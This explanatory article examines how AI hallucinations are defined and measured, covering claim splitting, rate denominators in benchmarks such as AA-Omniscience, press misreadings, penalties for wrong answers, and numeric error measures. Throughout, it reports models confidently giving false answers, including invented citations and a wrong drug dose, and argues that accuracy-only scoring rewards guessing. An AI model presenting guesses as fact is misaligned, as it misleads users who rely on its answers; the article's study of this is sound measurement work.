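# Measuring how bad AI hallucinations are: how often, how far from the truth, how believable and how harmful

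## What counts as a hallucination, and the ways one can be worse than another

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on very large collections of text, and they produce new text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Their output is fluent whether or not it is true, so a false sentence tends to look like the true ones around it. OpenAI's web post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the research paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because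 Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Evaluators usually measure hallucinations by asking a model a set of questions, marking each response correct or incorrect, and reporting the share that is wrong. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) criticises this practice for leaving out how severe the errors are. For example, it counts a birthday wrong by one day the same as a drug dose wrong by a factor of seven.

### False in the world, or missing from the source

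An evaluator needs something to check a statement against before calling it false, and researchers disagree about what that should be. Early machine translation researchers used the word "hallucination" for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. The word later came to cover false statements about the world in general.

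*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and shows the resulting confusion. Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

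Their remedy is a definition with the choice built in. The evaluator breaks a response *y* into a set of claims *C(y)*, where a claim is the smallest piece of a response that someone can check as true or false by itself. The evaluator also fixes a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the public record) and a conflict policy *P*, which is a rule for deciding which source wins when two disagree. A truth function *T* then gives each claim *c* one of three values: true, false or unknown. The response *y* to a prompt *x* hallucinates if and only if

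*T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*.

The reply about Holmes contains a false claim if the reference world is the passage, but none if it is the real world.

Definitions disagree about claims whose truth value is "unknown". *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short promotional texts that models wrote from hotel descriptions. One text called a hotel in Tampa pet-friendly, although the description did not mention pets. The claim may well be true. Under the definition from Liu and colleagues, it is unknown and therefore not a hallucination, but the wider definition at the start of this section counts it because the description does not support it. It is useful to distinguish a *factual error*, which contradicts the world, from a statement that *lacks support*, which has no basis in the source that the model was supposed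 to use. Much of the literature calls these failures of factuality and of faithfulness, respectively. It also uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. "Extrinsic" usually means output that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

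Checking a text against the real world and checking it against its input data can each misjudge some sentences. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had people check computer-written reports of basketball games. One system named a team's next opponent although its input held nothing about future games. Thomson and Reiter would count that sentence as an error only if the opponent was wrong, because they judged that users care about what really happened. Their standard therefore accepts a correct guess, even though a system that guesses will eventually be wrong. An evaluator who checks the text against its input data would catch the guess, but would also object to the statement that the Memphis Grizzlies played a home game in Memphis if the data recorded only "home".

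*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard and counts an answer as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or the prompt. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may say that the latest Summer Olympics were held in Tokyo in 2021. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If the model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where the document says they took place, the answer "Paris" does count, even though the games were in Paris. This distinction helps developers, because a model with outdated information needs a different fix from one that invents things, but it is much less useful to readers. An outdated answer misleads them as much as an invented one, and people outside the company that trained the model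 can rarely inspect the training data.

### Claims, abstentions and judges

Splitting a response into claims matters because most responses mix true and false claims. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and that he writes about alienation. The first claim is false (Jon Fosse won) and the second is true. Hedges are also part of a claim. "X is true" and "X is 70% likely to be true" are different claims, so an evaluator who removes the hedge is grading a claim the model did not make.

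A model's response can also be an *abstention*, in which it declines to answer or says that it does not know. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and regards an error as worse than an abstention. A wrong birthday leaves the user with a false belief, while a user told "I don't know" can look elsewhere. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would build this distinction into the definition by reserving "hallucination" for confident errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless.

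Thomson and Reiter estimated that having people find the mistakes in one 300-word basketball report costs about 30 US dollars in payments and fees, plus half an hour of a researcher's time. Many evaluators now use an *automated judge* instead, a language model that grades other models' responses. These judges are cheap and fast, but they also make mistakes.

### Why a yes-or-no label is too coarse

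Even with a fixed standard and a patient judge, an evaluator will find statements that fit neither "true" nor "false". In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025), Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, collects such cases from tests of real systems. He objects to the many papers and datasets that treat hallucination as a binary property.

Some statements are true and still mislead. A basketball report gave Marc Gasol's points for the Grizzlies and continued, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Medical notes can mislead in the same way. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022), five clinicians compared computer-written notes with recordings of mock consultations. One note described a patient who had been off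 sick for a few days as "not working", as if the patient had no job. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue. That is sensible for anyone who cares about users, but it makes the label depend on the reader, since a fan who knows which team Thomas played for is not misled. An evaluator can limit the problem by writing out the implied claim ("Thomas played for the Grizzlies") and checking that.

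The truth of other statements depends on what a word means. Annotators disagreed about whether a team's "frontcourt" had done most of the damage in a game, because some took the word to cover three players and others two. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary but dropped it, partly because annotators who already had a meaning in mind might never consult it. Statements with subjective words are even harder to judge. For example, a driver and a walker could reasonably disagree about whether a hotel text is right to call an attraction 10 km away "close".

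It is unsettled whether contradictions count as hallucinations. In an example from Moramarco and colleagues, a consultation note recorded "no family history of bowel issues" and also a father with a history of colon cancer. At least one of these statements is false, but nobody can tell which without the recording. Reiter treats this as a borderline case and reports that Moramarco and colleagues count contradictions as hallucinations even if nobody knows the truth. However, their own list of error types has separate headings for contradictions and hallucinations.

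The number of errors can be just as uncertain. If a report credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds, an annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the reading with fewer mistakes, but this is only a convention.

Reiter's essay gives examples of these cases but no frequencies. The basketball study provides a rough estimate. Of 418 errors in 21 reports, 19 were true statements that misled through their context, and the three annotators reached no majority on another 21. Together these make up about one error in ten. The systems predate modern chatbots and made many crude mistakes with numbers and names, so the share of such cases may be larger in the output of a better model.

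Reiter's most consequential objection is that a system with more hallucinations can be the better one, provided that fewer of them do damage. If a system summarises a consultation and wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care. If it wrongly records that the patient's wife was vomiting, probably nothing happens. Suppose system A makes 12 errors in a hundred notes, one of them about the patient's own symptoms, and system B makes 6, four of them about the patient's symptoms. A is the better choice only if an error about the patient's symptoms does more than three times as much damage as any other error.

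### Five things to measure

An evaluator who wants more than a count has four further properties to choose from, and each needs a definition of its own.

*Frequency* is how often a model hallucinates. It is usually measured by the hallucination rate, which is the number of false statements divided by the number of claims, questions or questions the model answered. *Magnitude* is how far a false statement is from the truth. *Plausibility* is how believable a statement looks to a given reader before any checking, and its opposite is outlandishness. *Detectability* is the probability that a given reader or checker notices that a false statement is false. *Consequence* is the damage a false statement does if someone relies on it.

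"Severity" can mean magnitude, detectability, consequence or a rater's overall grade, and writers often use it for several of these at once. A severity score means little until its author specifies which. A *severity distribution* gives the share of a model's errors at each level of a severity scale. The *undetected-error rate* is the share of all statements that are false and go unnoticed, so it combines frequency with detectability. If 10 statements in 100 are false and the reader catches 7 of them, the rate is 3%.

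A user might ask why Britain's National Health Service (NHS) held an inquiry into methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, psoriasis and some cancers. A correct response might be: "The NHS convened the inquiry in 2000, after the death of a patient who had accidentally taken a higher dose every day. People with arthritis normally take the drug once a week, and 15 mg is a standard dose." Each row below changes one claim in that response to show how the measures differ. The entries are illustrative judgements, not measurements. Frequency has no column because it describes a model's whole output, not a single claim.

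| False claim | Magnitude | Plausibility | Detectability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inquiry began in 2001 | One year | High | Low, unless the reader looks up the date | Almost none |
| The person who died was a nurse who had handled the drug | Right event, wrong person | Fairly high | Low for most readers | Small: some needless worry |
| The inquiry followed the judgment in *Hallam v Eastmere Health Authority*, an invented case | Undefined: no real case to measure from | High: it has the form of a real citation | Low on reading, high after a search of court records | None for a curious reader, serious for a lawyer who cites it |
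| The inquiry found that the Moon had prescribed the tablets | Enormous | None | Almost certain | None |
| People with arthritis take 15 mg once a day | One word, or seven times the weekly amount | High for a patient, low for a pharmacist | Low for a patient, high for a pharmacist | Possibly fatal |

The Moon answer is the furthest from the truth here, but among the least harmful. Measured in words, the dose answer is only slightly wrong, since it says "day" instead of "week" and 15 mg is an ordinary amount, but it could be among the most harmful. Methotrexate has a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose and an unusual weekly schedule, which makes accidental overdose a particular risk, as *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* explains. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who took 15 mg five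 days in a row and developed mouth sores and blistering skin. Danish registers hold 173 errors with the drug, nine of them fatal, according to *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis*. No language model was involved in these errors, but they indicate what can happen when someone acts on a wrong instruction. The same report attributes daily use to mistakes by clinicians and pharmacists as well as patients, so the table's "high" rating for a pharmacist is far from a guarantee.

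The invented court case shows that a hallucination can be both plausible and easy to detect. It looks entirely credible, but a search of court records would expose it within minutes. The harm it does depends on the reader, who may or may not run that search. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) lists the use case, the level of trust and the user's expertise among the factors that determine how harmful a hallucination is. *Specifying hallucinations*, an early essay in the Interconnects newsletter, similarly observed that medical systems may hallucinate at the same rate as systems in other fields but carry a far higher risk. Some evaluators have begun to account for these differences in harm. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read handwritten or printed prescriptions, counts invented drugs separately from invented administrative details, because only the drugs can directly harm a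 patient.

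## Counting false statements: units, denominators and refusals to answer

Evaluators have to count errors before they can weigh them by harm. They can count false claims or responses that contain at least one, and then divide the count by different totals. People call each result "the hallucination rate", even though these rates can rank the same models in opposite order.

### False claims and flawed responses

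Suppose that each claim in a response is false with probability *p*, and that errors are independent, so that one false claim makes another neither more nor less likely. A response of *n* claims is then entirely true with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the probability that it contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If model A makes 20 claims per response and gets 2% of its claims wrong, about 33% of its responses contain an error. Model B gets 1% of its claims wrong but makes 60 per response, so about 45% of its responses contain an error. The two models would have the same share of responses with errors if B made about 40 claims per response.

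The rate that matters depends on what the user does with the text. Someone who looks up one fact in a long response should prefer B, because each of its claims is half as likely to be false. Someone who forwards whole responses to a client without checking them should prefer A, or ask B for shorter responses.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer responses. The share of flawed responses would be 2% for A and 1% for B if every flawed response were false throughout, but 40% and 60% if no response contained more than one false claim. The formula is useful for seeing how length affects this share, but evaluators have to count flawed responses directly to measure it.

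Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, in which models read case documents and write memos, deposition summaries and other legal papers. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one automated judge lists possible false statements in each paper, and another re-examines the list and dismisses the weak ones. The company reports both the average number of hallucinations per task and a headline score, which gives zero to any task with even one material hallucination, however good the rest of the work.

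Errors per task and the share of tasks with an error can rank models differently. Suppose that across 120 tasks, model C makes 30 material errors in 30 different tasks, while model D makes 60 in just 10 tasks. C has half as many errors per task (0.25 against 0.5) but has errors in three times as many tasks. A law firm that throws away any memo with an error would prefer D, while an editor who corrects errors one by one would prefer C. Both figures miss errors in citations to case law, which the check leaves out, so a memo that relied on an invented judgment such as *Hallam v Eastmere Health Authority* could pass.

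### Splitting long responses into claims

To find a claim-level rate, an evaluator has to divide each response into claims and check every one. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) automated both steps for 14 models, using 10,923 prompts across nine tasks and a unit suited to each task. For programming tasks, the unit was a package (a bundle of ready-made code that a program can import), and a script looked up each package in Python's public package index. When the task was to find academic references, the unit was a paper's title, and the checker searched for it in Semantic Scholar, a research database. For summaries of news articles, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 broke each summary into independent facts and judged whether the article supported them.

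The choice of unit limits which errors an evaluator can find. If the unit is an imported package, a program that imports only real packages gets a perfect score even if it computes the wrong answer. Similarly, a reference to a real paper passes even if the paper contradicts the claim beside it, a limitation Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4's hallucination score ranged from 4% to 86% across tasks, so an average would depend mostly on which tasks the evaluator picked.

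Automated checkers add mistakes. The researchers checked 100 units by hand from each of three tasks. Their judgement agreed with the automated one on 91% of units from summaries, 92% from simplified texts and 83% from questions about historical meetings that never happened. Even a checker with 91% agreement can greatly overstate the error rate when false claims are rare. Suppose 4% of claims are false, and the checker misjudges 9% of true claims and 9% of false ones. In every hundred claims, it flags about 9 of the 96 true ones and nearly all of the 4 false ones. The measured rate is therefore about 12%, three times the real figure.

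Even if an evaluator checks every claim correctly, the error rate depends on how they average the results. Suppose one response has 2 claims and another has 98, and each contains one false claim. Pooling the claims gives 2 errors in 100, or 2%. Averaging the two responses' own rates (50% and about 1%) gives 25.5%. Ravichander and colleagues use the second method, so a short response counts as much as a long one. They leave out responses in which the model abstained.

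Both averages reward a model for saying little. The share of a model's claims that are true is its *precision*, and a model can reach 100% by making one safe claim and stopping. In the programming task, the small model Alpaca 7B invented no packages, but it seldom wrote a useful program. To correct for this, Ravichander and colleagues add a *response ratio*, the share of prompts that the model answers, and a *utility score*. When the model should answer, its utility score is the share of its claims that are true, or 0 if it refuses. When it should refuse, it gets 1 for refusing and 0 for answering. One prompt it should refuse is about a supposed meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Even the best model answered 29% of the time when it should have refused.

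The utility score accounts for refusals to answer but only partly for short answers. A response with a single true claim scores 1, while a response with 38 true claims and 2 false ones scores 0.95. An evaluator can correct for this by also measuring *recall*, the share of the facts needed for a good response that the model supplies. If a good biography needs 50 facts and all the true claims are among them, the one-claim response has a recall of 2% and the longer one 76%. However, someone has to choose those 50 facts, and two sensible editors would choose different ones.

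### What to divide by

Short factual questions avoid most of these difficulties because each answer is a single claim, but the evaluator still has to choose a denominator. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in November 2025, shows how much that choice affects the result.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Most are hard enough that only a specialist would know the answer. The model has no web access and is told to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. An automated judge then gives each answer one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect,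 and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *m* the number that are partly correct, *w* the number that are wrong and *a* the number of abstentions. *N* is the total, *c* + *m* + *w* + *a*. The company reports three figures:

accuracy = *c* / *N*

net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N*

hallucination rate = *w* / (*m* + *w* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means that the model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator, since it leaves out every question the model got right. It estimates how often the model answers the remaining questions wrongly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know or giving a vaguer answer that is true.

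The table below applies three denominators to four models from the original test. The correct answers and published rates come from Jackson and colleagues, except Claude 4.1 Opus's rate, which is calculated from its accuracy and its net score of 4.8. The other columns are calculated from these figures, and the last one leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, share of answers that were right or wrong |
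|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest rate of the four models by two of the denominators and the highest by the third. It gave the fewest wrong answers overall because it abstained often. But more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, a larger share than for any other model in the table, so its users had the most reason to doubt an answer they received. All of these figures also depend on the difficulty of the questions. The company chose questions that leading models found hard, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the models may compare differently on other questions.

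In the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between those figures is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. But it failed to answer only 21% of questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.) Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B has 8%.

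Claude Fable's 57% applies to questions the model doesn't know the answer to. A user who asks one is more likely to get a false answer than a warning, which matters a great deal to anyone who works on obscure subjects. Across all these questions, though, the model gives a wrong answer only about 12% of the time. Counting only answers that are either right or wrong, about 13% are wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to a much smaller share of the questions it can't answer than Claude Fable does, but it also answers fewer questions correctly overall. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) places it among the models that get at least 45% of questions right. Claude Fable at various settings holds the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 65%. Within that range, a rate of 4.2% means roughly 2 wrong answers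 per hundred questions. Claude Fable therefore gives about 13 to 34 more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 10 more wrong ones.

LFM3-1.7B's 8% is even less informative by itself. It means that the model answers at most about 8% of all questions wrongly, fewer than Claude Fable does, but the share it answers correctly can't be worked out from this rate. A model with the same rate and an accuracy of 5% would abstain on nearly every question and still give more wrong answers than right ones.

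The rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had abstained on, it has 80 correct answers, the same 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its rate is now 10/20, or 50%, although its users are no worse off.

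### How the press misread the rate

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Most readers take the term to mean the share of all answers that are false, and several press accounts have misread the benchmark this way. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reported that rates across 26 top models ranged from 22% to 94%, without giving the denominator. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) identifies the benchmark as AA-Omniscience and the model with the 22% rate as a version of Grok 4.20. MyBusinessFuture concluded that even the best model answers incorrectly about one time in five, and Voss wrote that the model hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. If the model answered half the questions correctly, it would have given false answers to 11% of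 all the questions.

A DeepLearning.AI article, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But it gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of its answers. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, which was 46% of the total. Incorrect answers were therefore 88% of 46%, or about 40% of all questions, and the net score (correct minus incorrect) should be about 54 − 40, or 14. The article gives 13, which is within rounding.

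The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* was more accurate in explaining that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance, but it described the denominator as "all incorrect attempts", which would leave out abstentions. A model that declined 90 questions and answered 10 wrongly would then have a rate of 100% instead of 10%.

Changes to the questions can mislead readers too. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, which models had come to answer too easily, and 600 that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected others. Most models' net scores fell, which the company attributes to the new dataset, not to any decline in the models.

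A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20, has an accuracy of 60% and a net score of 40. If the evaluator removes 40 easy questions that the model answered correctly, its accuracy falls to 33% and its net score to zero. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Claude Fable's score of 67 therefore can't be compared directly with the top score of 4.8 on the original test. The same problem affects any claim about progress across model generations.

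### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The rates so far describe answers that models have already given, but benchmark scores also influence how later models behave, because developers rely partly on them when choosing training methods and deciding which models to release. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of scoring encourages hallucination.

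In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It can learn grammar and spelling because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it may have to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts after this stage is at least roughly the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

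Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but scoring models by accuracy gives developers a reason not to teach this. Accuracy awards 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model that always guesses gets the highest expected score. OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a response judged fair despite containing hallucinations.

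An old remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the average result of a guess is

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*).

This is above zero only if *q* is greater than the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error.

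To follow such a rule, a model must estimate fairly well how likely its answer is to be right. Some benchmarks measure this directly through *calibration error*, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence in each answer would have no calibration error.

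A penalty for wrong answers can also reward abstention too heavily. A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of zero, which Jackson and colleagues calculated would have put it fourth out of the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience test. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The company's overall Intelligence Index combines the results differently, giving up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. On that index, a model that always abstained would get 5 of the 15 points, while one that answered every question and got 40% right would get 4.

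### Telling the model the rules

Students guess less freely when an exam penalizes wrong answers, but a model that sees only the question can't adjust to a penalty in this way. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, in which the prompt states how the evaluator will score correct answers, errors and abstentions. The model can then use the scoring rules to decide whether to guess or abstain.

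They tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave after a simple check for hallucinations. For the check, the model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

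Each cell in the table below gives the result without the check, then with it. The first two columns of results come from prompts that did not mention scoring. The last column comes from prompts that stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores by subtraction.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Average score, penalty of 1 stated |
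|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt included the rule, the check improved every model's score. It also helped when the prompt told models that there was no penalty and that they should always guess. That result is less impressive than it looks, because abstaining made no sense under that rule and the researchers used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

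Stating the rule raised scores even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose the most when models were told to guess, from 37% to 46%. Its lower figure partly reflected caution, so accuracy measured without a stated rule depends on both a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess.

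The models were still far too confident. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A stated rule evidently helps a model to adjust, but these models adjusted far too little. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised, and it was not a controlled comparison between the models, which ran at their default settings. The check also misses any error that a model repeats in both of its answers, a limit that accuracy figures don't reveal.

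### Rescoring two models

OpenAI's published results for two of its own models show that even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-mini, which the company lists as gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The next table shows both models' scores under three penalties, in points per 100 questions.

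| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini takes the lead once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 of the credit for a correct answer, and almost anyone who relies on a model's answers would set it at least that high. Once the penalty passes about 0.85, however, GPT-5-mini scores worse than a model that always abstains. The AA-Omniscience formula would give hallucination rates of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-mini.

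The models did not know about the penalties when they answered, so this rescoring may underrate a model that would have abstained more often if the prompt had mentioned them. Kalai and colleagues ran both models again and at first obtained similar results: o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. They then told both models that there was no penalty and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, narrowly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Only the prompt had changed, so a hallucination rate means little unless the evaluator also reports what the prompt said about guessing.

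The choice of penalty also affects the comparison between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable is ahead. Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it at a penalty somewhere between about 1.3 and 3.5, depending on its exact accuracy. Given the same test results, a pub quiz writer would probably choose Claude Fable and a pharmacist would probably choose Gemini 4 Carbon, and both choices would be defensible.

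Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Tests that don't state such a rule are closer to ordinary use in that respect. Kalai and colleagues' three categories also don't cover a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", which gives the reader a date and a warning that it may be wrong.

A more basic limit is that a single penalty treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry. An evaluator can allow for this by stating a higher penalty for questions about lifts. But two wrong answers to the same question can also differ in how much harm they do. If a lift can safely carry 600 kg, an answer of 500 kg means that some people have to wait for the next one, while an answer of 1,200 kg could get people killed.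 A penalty that depends only on the question deducts the same number of points for both answers. Only a scheme that weights different types of error can distinguish them.

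## Measuring how far a false statement is from the truth

The lift's true limit is 600 kg, so the wrong answer of 500 kg is off by 100 kg and the wrong answer of 1,200 kg is off by 600 kg, which makes the second error six times as large in magnitude. Magnitude is easiest to measure when the answer is a number, but even then an evaluator has to choose among measures that can give conflicting results.

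### Numbers

Let *x* be the true value and *y* the model's answer. Three common measures are:

absolute error = |*y* − *x*|

relative error = |*y* − *x*| / |*x*|

log error = |ln(*y* / *x*)|

Absolute error is the gap between the stated value and the true value, in the units of the quantity, such as people or milligrams. Relative error expresses that gap as a share of the true value. Log error depends only on the factor by which the answer is off, so answers of half and twice the true value count as equally wrong.

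| Truth | Answer | Absolute error | Relative error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town has 40,000 people | 4,000 | 36,000 people | 90% | 2.30 (a factor of 10) |
| A town has 40,000 people | 90,000 | 50,000 people | 125% | 0.81 (a factor of 2.25) |
| A weekly dose is 15 mg | 1.5 mg | 13.5 mg | 90% | 2.30 (a factor of 10) |
| A weekly dose is 15 mg | 30 mg | 15 mg | 100% | 0.69 (a factor of 2) |
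| The Battle of Hastings was in 1066 | 1076 | 10 years | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| The first Moon landing was in 1969 | 1979 | 10 years | 0.5% | 0.005 |

Absolute and relative error both rank 90,000 as the worse answer for the town, but log error ranks 4,000 as worse. The ranking of the two doses reverses in the same way. For a positive quantity, an answer that is too low can't have a relative error above 100% unless it is negative, while an answer that is too high can have a relative error of any size. Relative error therefore gives a model only a small penalty for guessing far too low. Log error removes this bias, although it can't handle zero or negative values. It also doesn't measure harm, since a double dose may do more harm than a tenth of one.

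Log errors are hard to read, so *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) converts them into percentages by dividing the larger number by the smaller and subtracting 1. The two answers about the town then have errors of 900% and 125%.

Dates need absolute error. Relative error makes a ten-year mistake in the date of the Battle of Hastings nearly twice as bad as the same mistake about the Moon landing, only because of where the calendar starts. An evaluator who thinks ten years matter more for recent events can divide the error by the time since the event, which gives about 1% for Hastings and 18% for the Moon landing.

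Relative error has a similar problem with temperatures. Suppose a model gives one city's average temperature as 2°C when it is 1°C, and another's as 30°C when it is 20°C. The relative errors are 100% and 50%. In Fahrenheit, the same answers have relative errors of 5% and 26%, so the second mistake becomes the worse one.

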